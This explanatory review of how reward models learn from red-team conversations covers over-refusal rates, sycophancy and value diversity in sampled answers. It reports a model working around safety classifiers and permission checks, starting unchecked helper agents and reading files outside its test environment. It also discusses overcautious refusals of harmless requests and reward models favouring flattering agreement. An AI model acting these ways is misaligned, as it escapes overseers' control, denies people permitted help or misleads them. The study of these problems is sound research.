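A reward model's accuracy doesn't show what an assistant will learn from it. In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) trained a reward model to predict which Reddit comments score well, then used it to train six language models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. With ordinary chat prompts, all six became slightly better at recognizing humor and less truthful on a test of common misconceptions. The models never saw Reddit text during this training, so the loss of truthfulness probably came from the reward. With Reddit conversations as prompts, the results were mixed, and three of the six became more truthful.

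Scott and Roberts also gave a second reward model the subreddit and time of each post. This information helped it predict Reddit scores with about 3 to 4% higher accuracy than the first, but an assistant's answer has no subreddit. The second model worked less well for training assistants. One of the two assistants trained with it became more toxic than before training, although the original reward model had made the same assistant less toxic.

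## Conversations produced by red teams

Most people want an assistant's help with something harmless, so the failures that would do the most damage rarely appear in ordinary conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes some failures that Anthropic caught while monitoring use of Mythos 5.1 inside the company. In fewer than 0.01% of completions, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or started helper agents with the checks turned off.

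Red teams deliberately write prompts that are likely to go wrong, which makes such cases common in their conversations. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, compared the themes of red-team conversations with those of real conversations that users had flagged as unsatisfactory. Requests for help with malicious acts made up 21% of the sample from an Anthropic red team and 0.4% of the flagged conversations. Advice and recommendations made up 0.5% of the red-team sample and 30% of the flagged conversations.

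The 0.4% figure probably underestimates the rate in real use, because someone who asks for help with a crime and gets it has no reason to flag the answer. But a red team can also leave out subjects that users flag. Software and image analysis made up 13% of the flagged conversations but appeared only once among Anthropic's 3,767.

### How Anthropic collected its harmlessness data

The harmlessness half of HH-RLHF came from a red team that Anthropic hired. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the 324 workers, all in the United States. Anthropic recruited 307 of them on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where it paid $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, and 17 on Upwork, where it paid $20 an hour.

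Anthropic asked the workers to make the assistant behave badly and gave them a short list of example topics, but it didn't define "harmful". To protect the workers, it encouraged them to avoid topics they would find too upsetting. At each turn the interface showed two answers, and the worker chose the more harmful one. The conversation continued from that answer, usually for no more than four turns. Each choice also produced a comparison in which the other answer counted as better.

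About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the 38,961 attempts. In a sample of 1,000, the most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, unethical behavior such as lying, and bullying. Child abuse, self-harm, human trafficking and terrorism were less common, probably in part because workers could avoid distressing topics. Payment per task also encouraged repetition, and some workers sent long runs of nearly identical requests for insults. Nobody asked for harmful code, although the models had been trained partly on Python. Anthropic staff found successful kinds of attack that the workers had missed.

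Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used these comparisons together with others on helpfulness. The balance between the two changed as the project went on:

| Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Initial model, showing only the answers a reward model scored highest | 52,000 | 2,000 |
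| Models trained with RLHF, updated about weekly | 22,000 | 0 |

By the last stage, annotators were judging the newest models for helpfulness, but the reward model still learned about harm almost entirely from conversations with the initial model.

Bai and colleagues identified a more basic problem with how they had collected the harmlessness data. Annotators kept the better answer in helpfulness conversations, which tended to improve as a result, but kept the worse answer in red-team conversations, which deteriorated. After the first turn of a red-team conversation, the reward model therefore learned which of two answers was less bad in a conversation that had already gone wrong, with little evidence of what an excellent reply would be.

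The researchers wanted the assistant to act as what they called a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request is harmful and perhaps trying to talk the person out of it. They recommended that other developers have annotators choose the best answer instead. But when they tried this in early versions, some workers got confused by having to provoke harm and then pick the least harmful answer.

### Why refusal wins

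When annotators judge responses to provocative prompts only for harm, "I can't answer that" is a nearly perfect answer. To give it, a model only has to recognize that a prompt looks dangerous, which is much easier than learning to be helpful. These annotators also can't penalize a model for refusing a harmless request, such as a question about locks from someone locked out of their own home.

Early models in Anthropic's project gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. The trained model's scores on red-team prompts were near the top of the range in the reward model's comparison data, while its scores on helpfulness prompts were well within that range. The researchers partly fixed the problem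 by using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning.

The red teams' harmlessness comparisons lacked harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process. Strengthening a model's refusal of harmful prompts can make it refuse this one too. More comparisons of harmful prompts would not have helped much, because a model that already refuses those prompts has little left to learn from them.

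How developers write refusals also affects what models learn. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split the example answers in safety training data into a stock refusal and an explanation of why the request is harmful. Training on the stock refusals made models rely on superficial cues. Training on the explanations alone reduced false refusals and kept safety at a comparable level. The study used example answers rather than comparisons between answers, but its results suggest that reward models should be trained on comparisons that favor good explanations over curt refusals.

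### How often models refuse harmless requests

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, most of them small and well behind the current frontier. Other language models judged the answers. The table shows some of the results on OR-Bench, a test built around harmless prompts that look risky.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts that got an unsafe answer |
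|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates had a correlation of −0.03, so safer models did not consistently over-refuse more. Qwen did well on both measures, while Airavata did badly on both. Refusal rates were also more similar within model families than between them, which suggests that developers' training choices affect refusal more than model size does.

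Some refusals depended on who the prompt mentioned. On another test, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. The slightly older Llama-3-8B refused to respond when someone wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. A reward model could learn to favor such refusals if most mentions of a group in its training data came from prompts meant to provoke hate speech, although Al Hasan and Biswas didn't trace the refusals to particular training data.

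Anthropic's tests of its own models give much lower figures. According to the *Claude 4.1 System Card*, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of harmless requests in August 2025. *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on LessWrong, reports 0.23% for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. The harmless requests that Opus 4.5 refused were mostly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking.

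The refusal rate for a single topic can be higher than the average. According to Section 8 of an unofficial summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card, Opus 4.6 refused 0.67% of harmless requests about child safety, while Mythos Preview refused 0.04%.

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. In its September card, the company reported that Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused but gave undesirable answers to harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. On coding tasks related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. These are all Anthropic's own tests, so they cover only the kinds of harmless request it thought to include.

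Users may see many more refusals than these figures suggest, because some products add separate classifiers that block requests regardless of how the model would respond. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that about 8% of Claude Fable 5's tasks in one independent test were rerouted to a weaker model. Another tester, Vals AI, recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic says the classifiers in Fable 5.1 block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch. Retraining the reward model would not remove these refusals, so a developer investigating over-refusal should first test the model without its classifiers.

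### Who attacks and who judges

Of the 324 people who red-teamed models for Anthropic, 115 answered a survey about themselves. Ninety-four were white, one was Hispanic and none was under 25. The survey was anonymous, so Ganguli and colleagues couldn't check whether workers' backgrounds affected which harms they found.

STAR partly tested this question. Its 225 participants attacked a Google model in January 2024, in 8,360 conversations that averaged 16 turns. A program wrote each participant's instructions by filling in a template at random. The instructions specified which rule to try to make the model break, how hard to push and what kind of use to imitate. For rules on hate speech and stereotypes, they also named a group to target by race, gender or both. Half of the attacks that targeted a group were meant to come from members of that group and half from other people.

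Two annotators then rated whether the model had broken the rule, on a four-point scale, and explained their reasons. If their ratings were at least two points apart, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating. Medical professionals judged medical conversations, and fact-checkers judged those on public affairs. Members of the targeted group normally judged attacks on that group, but Weidinger and colleagues also had outsiders judge some of these attacks for comparison.

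The attackers' backgrounds made no significant difference to their success, but the annotators' backgrounds did affect the ratings. Annotators from the targeted group said the model had broken a rule in 45% of cases. The figure for outsiders is 30% in the paper's text and 39% in a table, and the results for the separate rules fit 39% better. The rates for hate speech were 50% for members and 41% for outsiders. The rates for stereotypes were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be chance.

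Members objected more often to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders objected more often when the model did not challenge a user's offensive remark. Outsiders were also more likely to cite a refusal or disclaimer as a reason to call a conversation acceptable. If this pattern is general, a reward model trained mostly on outsiders' judgments would reward disclaimers too much.

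STAR can't show whether attackers from different backgrounds would look for different harms, because the program chose their targets. When people choose topics freely, as in PRISM, their choices vary with who they are.

Assigning the targets also helped reveal a pattern that a red team could have missed by covering race and gender separately. The model was no more likely to produce hate or stereotypes about one race than another, or about one gender than another, but it was more likely to reproduce stereotypes about women of color than about white men.

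Annotators also disagree within groups. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. After the researchers removed 19 careless raters, each conversation had 104 ratings, compared with the usual three to five. A second set has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from a pool of 173 people in India and the United States.

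In the first set, just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and the rest were "unsure". Suppose that exactly a third of people would call a particular conversation unsafe. A majority of three randomly chosen annotators would call it unsafe with probability

$$3 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^3 = \tfrac{7}{27} \approx 26\%.$$

So about a quarter of such conversations would get one label and the rest the other, purely because of who happened to judge them.

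Google's safety experts disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of the conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and the majority "safe" in 30%, and the reverse happened in 4%. The experts may have noticed dangers that the raters missed. They also write the company's rating guidelines, so they may instead have applied its policy more strictly. A developer who replaces a crowd with experts would probably get a more cautious reward model, whether or not it is more accurate.

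### Crowds, experts, public events and automated teams

Large developers now combine several kinds of red team. According to Anthropic's September 2026 card, the company hires crowd workers for adversarial testing, runs automated audits of the model's behavior and brings in outside evaluators. One outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a vulnerability to read files outside its test environment.

| Red team | Tends to find | Tends to miss |
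|---|---|---|
| Hired crowd | Offensive language, bias, help with familiar crimes | Harms that take expertise to recognize; topics workers avoid; faults in coding |
| Domain experts | Dangerous or false answers in their own field | Problems outside it; how an answer affects people unlike them |
| Public exercise | Leaks of passwords and personal data; wrong answers in math | Help with malicious acts; faults in everyday advice |
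| Automated team | Many variations on known failures | Themes missing from its starting examples or its list of topics |

The entries for crowds and public exercises come mainly from conversations that Ganguli et al. and Weidinger et al. analyzed. At the public exercise, held at the hacker conference DEF CON, participants sought help with malicious acts in only 35 of 3,883 sampled conversations. These teams attacked different models under different instructions, which may explain some of the contrast between them. The entries for experts and automated teams are based more on how those teams work than on their conversations.

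Crowd workers may get an answer about explosives without knowing whether the steps in it would work. Ganguli and colleagues couldn't tell whether their workers had the expertise to judge such answers. Experts could judge them but are expensive, and Weidinger and colleagues warn that detailed red-teaming instructions can get in an expert's way. They suggest using the instructions as a starting point.

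An automated red team is a program, usually built on a language model, that writes provocative prompts and checks the answers. It can run far more attempts than people can, without exposing anyone to upsetting material. But if its designers reward only successful attacks, it will tend to repeat whatever theme already works. One early method also started from conversations that human attackers had written, so those people chose its initial topics.

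Designers can enforce diversity by giving the program a quota for each combination of topic, user and situation, or by rewarding its first success in each. Even then, the program will search only the listed combinations, and a list can leave attacks out. When Anthropic's reviewers labeled attacks with 20 topic tags, "Other" was one of the common tags. Ganguli and colleagues planned to compare the diversity of human and automated attacks, and two years later Weidinger and colleagues still listed a comparison of their breadth as future work. A developer should therefore measure how many distinct themes an automated team covers, not just how many attacks succeed.

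### Mixing red-team material with ordinary prompts

A developer can combine these methods with ordinary prompts as follows:

1. List the harms that matter and the situations in which they could occur. Assign most attackers a random combination, as in STAR, and let the rest choose freely so that they can find harms missing from the list.
2. For each harmful topic, write harmless prompts that look dangerous. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses 18 types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, fiction, history and professional contexts. A language model writes five prompts for each combination, and a safety classifier removes any that really are harmful.
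3. Keep the harmless prompts that the current model refuses. *Safety for Whom?* drops them because it needs an acceptable answer from the model to train on, but for a reward model these are the most useful cases. If the model won't answer, a person or another model can.
4. Put these prompts in the same pool as ordinary ones and ask annotators for the best answer overall, taking both helpfulness and harm into account. As the experiment with HH-RLHF showed, even a small share of mixed judgments helps.
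5. Continue some red-team conversations from the better answer and others from the worse one, so that the data include both good recoveries and serious failures.
6. Record where each prompt came from and how likely it was to enter the pool.

The developer needs the last record to correct the weights. The pool contains far more harmful requests than the assistant will receive, so an unweighted reward model would learn from the wrong proportions. Weighting purely by expected use, however, would make the red team's work almost irrelevant. A reasonable compromise multiplies the loss on each comparison by

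$$w = \frac{\text{share of this kind of prompt in expected use}}{\text{share in the judged pool}} \times \text{cost of a mistake}$$

Suppose that annotators prefer a refusal in 90% of comparisons on harmful requests and 5% of those on harmless look-alikes, and that expected use includes 19 look-alikes for every harmful request. A deliberately crude reward model that detects only whether a prompt looks dangerous must give refusals the same bonus in both cases.

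| Comparisons used | Weighted share preferring refusal | Bonus for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests only | 90% | +2.2 |
| Equal numbers of both | 47.5% | −0.1 |
| Weighted by expected use | 9.3% | −2.3 |
| Weighted by use, with mistakes on harmful requests costing 100 times as much | 76% | +1.2 |

None of these bonuses is right for both kinds of prompt, so the weights only determine which mistakes the crude model makes. A better reward model can learn to tell a burglar from a locked-out homeowner when the conversation gives enough evidence, but only if the comparisons include examples of both. The weights then matter mainly when the evidence is unclear.

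The developer also has to choose the mix of prompts for the reinforcement learning step, as Bai and colleagues did when they changed theirs. After training, the developer should measure refusals of harmless prompts and harmful answers separately, since neither rate predicts the other. Samples of real use can provide the shares in the formula, but someone has to choose the factor of 100 by deciding how many homeowners it is acceptable to refuse in order to stop one burglar.

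## Sampling the answers that will be compared

Once developers have their prompts, they need answers for annotators to compare. The simplest source is the current policy, which can generate several answers to each prompt using very little compute. But its answers to the same prompt tend to be similar, and a reward model can learn about a trait only from pairs of answers that differ in that trait.

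This follows from the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only the difference between the two answers' scores. Suppose a reward model adds $w$ points to any answer that points out a mistake in the cover letter. If both answers point out a mistake, or neither does, $w$ cancels out, and the model fits the comparison equally well whatever $w$ is. A comparison can change $w$ only if one answer points out a mistake and the other doesn't.

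Traits also have to vary separately from each other. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give the example of a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough to hold toys. Every comparison involves a large red box and a small blue one, and the annotator always prefers the large one. A reward model can fit these comparisons perfectly, however many there are, by rewarding red, and may then favor a small red box over a large blue one.

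### Pairs that teach about sycophancy

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) applies this principle to prompts in which the user signals a false belief, such as that a flawed cover letter is ready to send. Each answer either agrees with the user or corrects them. A pair of answers that both agree, or both correct, can teach the reward model which kind of agreement or correction people prefer. Only a pair with one of each directly compares agreement with correction.

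For each prompt $x$, they summarize the annotators' leaning by averaging the log-odds over mixed pairs:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P(\text{agreeing answer wins})}{P(\text{correcting answer wins})}\right]$$

If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the developer has unlimited data, the reward model scores agreement higher on average if and only if $B(x)$ is positive.

$B$ can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose that in nine of ten mixed pairs the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time, and in the tenth it wins 1% of the time because it endorses something dangerous. Then $B$ is (9 × 0.405 − 4.595)/10, or about −0.09, so the reward model leans slightly toward correction. A few pairs in which agreement loses badly can outweigh many in which it wins narrowly, so leaving those few out can make the reward model lean toward agreement instead.

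When the policy already flatters people, ordinary sampling produces few mixed pairs, in which one answer corrects the user and the other doesn't. The reward model then has few comparisons from which it can learn to prefer the correction. If the policy corrects the user in a share $c$ of its answers and the developer draws two answers independently, the share of mixed pairs is $2c(1-c)$. In 1,000 comparisons, that gives 95 mixed pairs when $c$ is 5% and about 20 when $c$ is 1%.

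The analysis assumes that the reward model can give each answer any score, independently of the others. But real reward models rely on features that many answers share. If annotators prefer the warmer of two agreeing answers, and agreeing answers are usually warmer than corrections, the reward model may come to score agreeing answers higher than corrections without training on any mixed pairs, which contain one of each. The developer then needs mixed pairs to correct this bias.

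If annotators prefer to hear agreement, adding more mixed pairs will teach the reward model sycophancy more precisely. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because someone who holds a mistaken belief may prefer the answer that shares it.

The researchers tested public reward models on factual questions. In each prompt, the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, the researchers instructed a language model to write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average.

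The researchers then had an instruction-tuned model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favored agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. A developer can run the same check on a new reward model before training with it.

### What people want and what models offer

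The same problem arises when people want different things from an assistant. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If a model writes only secular replies, annotators who want a religious one can't show that preference.

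The researchers, most of them at Meta, measured how common this is. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips, writing help or advice on talking to one's mother. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, a nationally representative sample of 3,000 in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of the prompts and chose among four answers to each. One was the default answer of Llama 3.3, an open-weight Meta model. The same model wrote the other three when instructed to express different values. The researchers picked these three by hand, taking one from each end of a scale of values and one balanced answer.

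The main analysis uses two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (religion, family, respect for authority) to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression (individual autonomy, tolerance, a say in decisions). Traditional or survival answers score 0, balanced answers score 0.5, and secular-rational or self-expression answers score 1. A person's position on each scale is the average score of the answers they chose.

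People in every country were spread widely across both scales, with most near the middle. Results were similar across countries, which the researchers attribute to the everyday, nonpolitical prompts. Recruiting annotators in more countries would therefore not have been enough to capture this variety.

The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had GPT-4o place the answers on the two scales. On answers whose values the researchers had already labeled, GPT-4o was right 80 to 91% of the time, depending on the language and scale. In English, nearly all the models scored as both secular-rational and self-expressive. Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each scale and found that only 41% of people scored at or above both.

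The 41% figure shows that when people chose among answers with different values, many preferred a kind that the models seldom give. It doesn't show that the other 59% dislike what models write, because it leaves out every case in which a person chose Llama's default answer. Americans chose the default 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%, while random choice among the four answers would give 25%. People may have liked the default for its clarity or tone, whatever values it expressed, and they were judging answers to other people's questions. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others of its generation, so current ones may give more or less varied answers.

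### Why a higher temperature did not help

Developers usually get different answers to one prompt by sampling at random, and they control the randomness with a setting called temperature. A language model gives each possible next token $i$ a number $z_i$, and the temperature $\tau$ turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

At a temperature near zero, a model almost always picks its most likely next token, while at 1 it picks tokens with the probabilities it learned in training. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between temperature and the range of values in the answers. Even at a temperature of 1, averaged across models, only 15% of four-answer sets included an answer expressing traditional values, and 30% included one expressing survival values.

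Temperature changes how the model picks each token, but most alternative tokens lead to another wording of the same advice. "Healing takes time" may become "grief has no timetable", which is no closer to a prayer. The four answers are also drawn independently, so each has the same high chance of being the default. If a model gives a traditional answer 4% of the time, the chance of at least one in four draws is $1 - 0.96^4$, or 15%. Reaching 60% would take 23 draws, and even more for any prompt that almost never produces a traditional answer.

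The experiments didn't go above a temperature of 1. Higher temperatures would make every unlikely token more likely, including ones that would turn the answer into nonsense.

The researchers got much better results with a one-line instruction asking a model to write four answers in a single response that "represent diverse values". The model can take its earlier answers into account as it writes the later ones, so a secular first answer makes a secular second answer less likely. They call this negatively correlated sampling. It raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and with a survival answer from 30% to 53%, although the instruction named neither.

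### The effect on four training methods

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether more varied answers change what a model can learn. They took 5,463 opening prompts from the PRISM dataset and built three training sets that differed only in the answers. The first used ordinary samples from Llama 3.3. The second used PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 older models. The third used four diverse answers that Llama 3.3 generated together. In each set, GPT-4o acted as an annotator who cared only about one chosen value and marked the answer that best expressed it.

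The researchers adapted two Llama models to each set with four methods. The simplest put ten examples of preferred answers into the prompt. The second, supervised fine-tuning, trained the model to imitate the preferred answers. The third was DPO. The fourth, a reinforcement learning algorithm named GRPO, rewarded new answers that GPT-4o judged to express the value better than an answer from the set. The table shows the results for the smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, when the target was traditional values. Each figure is the share of test prompts on which GPT-4o judged the adapted model's answer more traditional than the original model's, so 50% means the method had no effect.

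| Method | Ordinary samples, one model | Ordinary samples, 21 models | Diverse answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 49.0% | 51.1% | 52.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 49.5% | 56.3% | 69.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 51.2% | 58.3% | 82.7% |

No method did much better than chance with ordinary samples from one model, even though the simulated annotator had a perfectly consistent preference. Using 21 models helped a little, but asking one model for diverse answers helped far more.

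Results for the other values were similar but less consistent. Averaged over all four values and both models, DPO reached 81% with diverse answers and 58% with the answers from 21 models. The figures were 75% and 56% for GRPO, 69% and 55% for fine-tuning, and 60% and 52% for examples in the prompt. The paper describes the gain as holding for every method and value, but when the smaller model got examples of survival values in its prompt, diverse answers reached only 42.8%, compared with 49.4% for those from 21 models.

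The GRPO results are also harder to interpret than those for DPO. On ordinary samples, GRPO tended to push models toward refusing everything when the target was traditional or survival values, and some replied "no" to almost any statement. To prevent this, the researchers raised the drift penalty, in some cases to eight times the level they used with diverse answers. Some of GRPO's weaker performance on ordinary samples may come from the higher penalty, whereas DPO used the same penalty for all three sets.

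No person judged these training pairs, and the same GPT-4o judge scored the results. It agreed with the researchers' hand labels on 86% of pairs for the traditional scale and 78% for the survival scale. Zhang and colleagues regard their negative result as stronger than their positive one. They showed that ordinary sampling can hide two of the broadest differences in human values, but they did not show that their instruction brings out every difference that matters.

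They then used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators saw three diverse answers and one default answer in the first turn of each conversation, and four diverse answers in later turns. Annotators were told to rely only on their own opinion, and they explained their choice in 44% of comparisons.

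The collection has its own gaps. Annotators needed some English to follow the instructions, and people over 55 had so much trouble with the software that some needed help by video call. The researchers had a model generate a shared list of prompts and told it to avoid politics, health and human rights. The collection can therefore include disagreements on those subjects only through prompts that annotators wrote themselves.

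### When two good traits go together

A reward model can fail to learn how much each trait matters if the traits always vary together, even when the answers vary a great deal. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured this in the experiment on truthfulness and following instructions, where following instructions counted three times as much as truthfulness. They drew training sets of 15,000 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a large collection of rated answers. The sets differed in how strongly the gap in truthfulness between paired answers correlated with the gap in following instructions.

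When one answer is better on both traits, it wins under any positive weights, so the pair reveals nothing about which trait matters more. Only a conflicting pair does, in which one answer is more truthful and the other follows the instruction better. If the gaps follow a normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, the share of conflicting pairs is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

The table combines this formula with the measured accuracy of the reward models. In the last column, every test pair was a conflicting one.

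| Correlation in training | Conflicting pairs, by the formula | Accuracy on new pairs like the training pairs | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on conflicting pairs fell by 6.7 points, but a developer who tested only on pairs like those in training would have seen a drop of 1.7 points. By the formula, the set with a correlation of 0.9 still contained about 2,100 conflicting pairs. The reward model could in principle have learned the right weights from them, but they provided much less evidence than 7,500 would have.

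A fixed rule decided which answer won, so the decline can't be due to careless annotators. But the researchers trained only small networks, as they did in their HH-RLHF experiment, and a full reward model might do better.

All four sets came from the same pool of answers, so the developer of a similar reward model may not need new answers. The formula gives about 28% conflicting pairs for UltraFeedback as a whole. Choosing different pairs can raise that share, but only for traits that somebody has already rated.

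Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also recommend creating pairs that differ in a single trait. A developer could take an answer that praises the cover letter, add one sentence about the misspelled company name, and change nothing else. If annotators prefer the edited version, the added sentence is almost certainly the reason. The researchers don't test this method, which depends on being able to change one trait without changing others. Here the extra sentence also makes the answer longer, so to control for length, some pairs should add a sentence of empty praise instead.

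Asking annotators for their reasons can also separate traits. Hwang and colleagues trained reward models for simulated robots on comparisons that came with a short explanation, such as "because it picks up the large box." These models were up to 1.5 times as accurate as models trained by other methods when the colors were swapped in the test. An explanation can show that color wasn't the reason for a choice even if every large box was red, but it can't reveal a preference for something that neither answer contained.

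### Refreshing the answers as the policy changes

Training changes what a model writes, so a set of answers that covers the important traits today can go out of date. Developers therefore keep collecting new answers.

This practice is older than chatbots. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games by having people compare short video clips of play. They normally kept collecting comparisons as the program improved. When they instead collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of what mattered. In Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The early clips came from a program that could barely play, so comparing them gave the reward model little information about winning.

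Meta applied the idea on a large scale to Llama 2, the chat model it released in 2023. It collected human comparisons in weekly batches and used the latest versions of the model to write the answers for the next batch. Meta had found that a reward model can quickly lose accuracy when the chat model starts writing answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. To add variety, Meta took the two answers in each pair from different versions of the model and varied the temperature.

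Kim and colleagues give a theoretical explanation for why refreshed answers need so many fewer comparisons. The first batch rules out many possible policies, so the updated policy is closer to the best one and generates more of the answers that distinguish the best policy from its near rivals. This makes each comparison in the next batch more informative. With a fixed set of answers, later comparisons are no more informative than the first. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, the theory implies that batches should be large at the beginning, when coverage is poor, and that another large batch should come at the end for precision. The batches in between can be smaller.

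Their experiments fit this account. In one, a small model learning to summarize Reddit posts kept improving over five rounds of fresh answers, while a copy that made five passes over the first round's answers soon stopped improving and then got worse. In another, they trained Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on general chat and compared its answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, adjusting for length. Before this training, the model won 32.0% of the time. Three passes over a fixed set of answers raised this to 41.3%. Training on fresh answers instead raised it to 39.8% after the first round, 43.2% after the second and 45.4% after the third. However, the model trained on fresh answers did worse on a test of common misconceptions, scoring 55.5% compared with 57.2% for the model trained on fixed answers.

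In both experiments, an existing reward model judged the answers and stayed fixed throughout. This keeps the comparison fair, but it means the experiments show only that fresh answers help the policy. They don't test whether fresh answers also keep a reward model accurate. The judgments also arrived instantly and cost almost nothing. A developer who relies on people has to wait for each batch of judgments, and may have changed the policy again by the time they arrive.

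Sampling new answers doesn't ensure variety either. If a policy has learned to praise every cover letter, its new answers will be praise too. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) warn more generally that a model that generates the answers being compared can pass on its biases through them.

Kim and colleagues propose drawing half of the answers from the current model and half from a fixed set, designed before training to cover every direction in which answers can differ. In their theory, two rounds are enough, however poor the initial coverage was. Designing the fixed half requires a calculation over all possible answers to every prompt, and their experiments don't include it. Fresh answers and deliberately chosen ones serve different purposes, so a developer has reason to use both.

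### Comparing the sources of answers

| Source of answers | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy only | Answers close to those the reward model will score | Few contrasts on anything the policy does consistently |
| Several models | Differences in style and ability, and a few in values | Models share many of the same defaults |
| Higher temperature | Different wordings | Little change in values; more errors at high settings |
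| Instruction to be diverse | Contrasts that the policy seldom produces by itself | Limited to what the model treats as diverse; may exaggerate |
| Edited pairs | Evidence about a single trait | Somebody must already suspect that the trait matters |
| Human-written answers | Views and solutions that no model offers | Slow and expensive; the reward model may learn to recognize human style |

Human-written answers may be most useful for finding what the other sources leave out. Before their main survey, Zhang and colleagues recruited about 200 people in each of the five countries and asked them to write the answers they would like to receive to four prompts. For other prompts, participants saw the model's answers and could describe an alternative if none suited them. The researchers sorted the written answers by the values they expressed and used the results to choose which values the survey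 would focus on. Having a thousand people write a few answers each takes far less work than writing a whole training set, and their answers can suggest traits to use in diversity instructions and edited pairs.

### The objection that nobody will see these answers

Developers might object that annotators' time is limited and should go to ordinary answers, since those are mostly what the reward model will have to score. If the policy gives a traditional answer 4% of the time, putting one in most sets uses a lot of that time on something users will rarely see. The survey gives this objection some support, since Americans chose the default answer more often than the other three combined.

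Engineered answers can also be caricatures. A model prompted to sound traditional may mention God in a reply about productivity, and annotators may reject the reply as odd. The reward model could then learn that people dislike traditional answers in general, when the annotators only disliked that one. Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk by telling the model not to announce a perspective with phrases like "As a X", though the model can still exaggerate.

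Models can still give these answers, however. The same Llama model wrote both the default answers and the diverse ones, and only the instruction changed. A user who mentions their faith could prompt a similar answer, and the reward model would then have to score it. Some of the 21 models also moved toward traditional and survival values when they answered in Hindi. Training can even make a rare answer common if the reward model overrates it.

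The objection is stronger for answers that the assistant doesn't give and shouldn't. A reply to the cover letter that contains only insults would lose every comparison and teach the reward model almost nothing about useful criticism.

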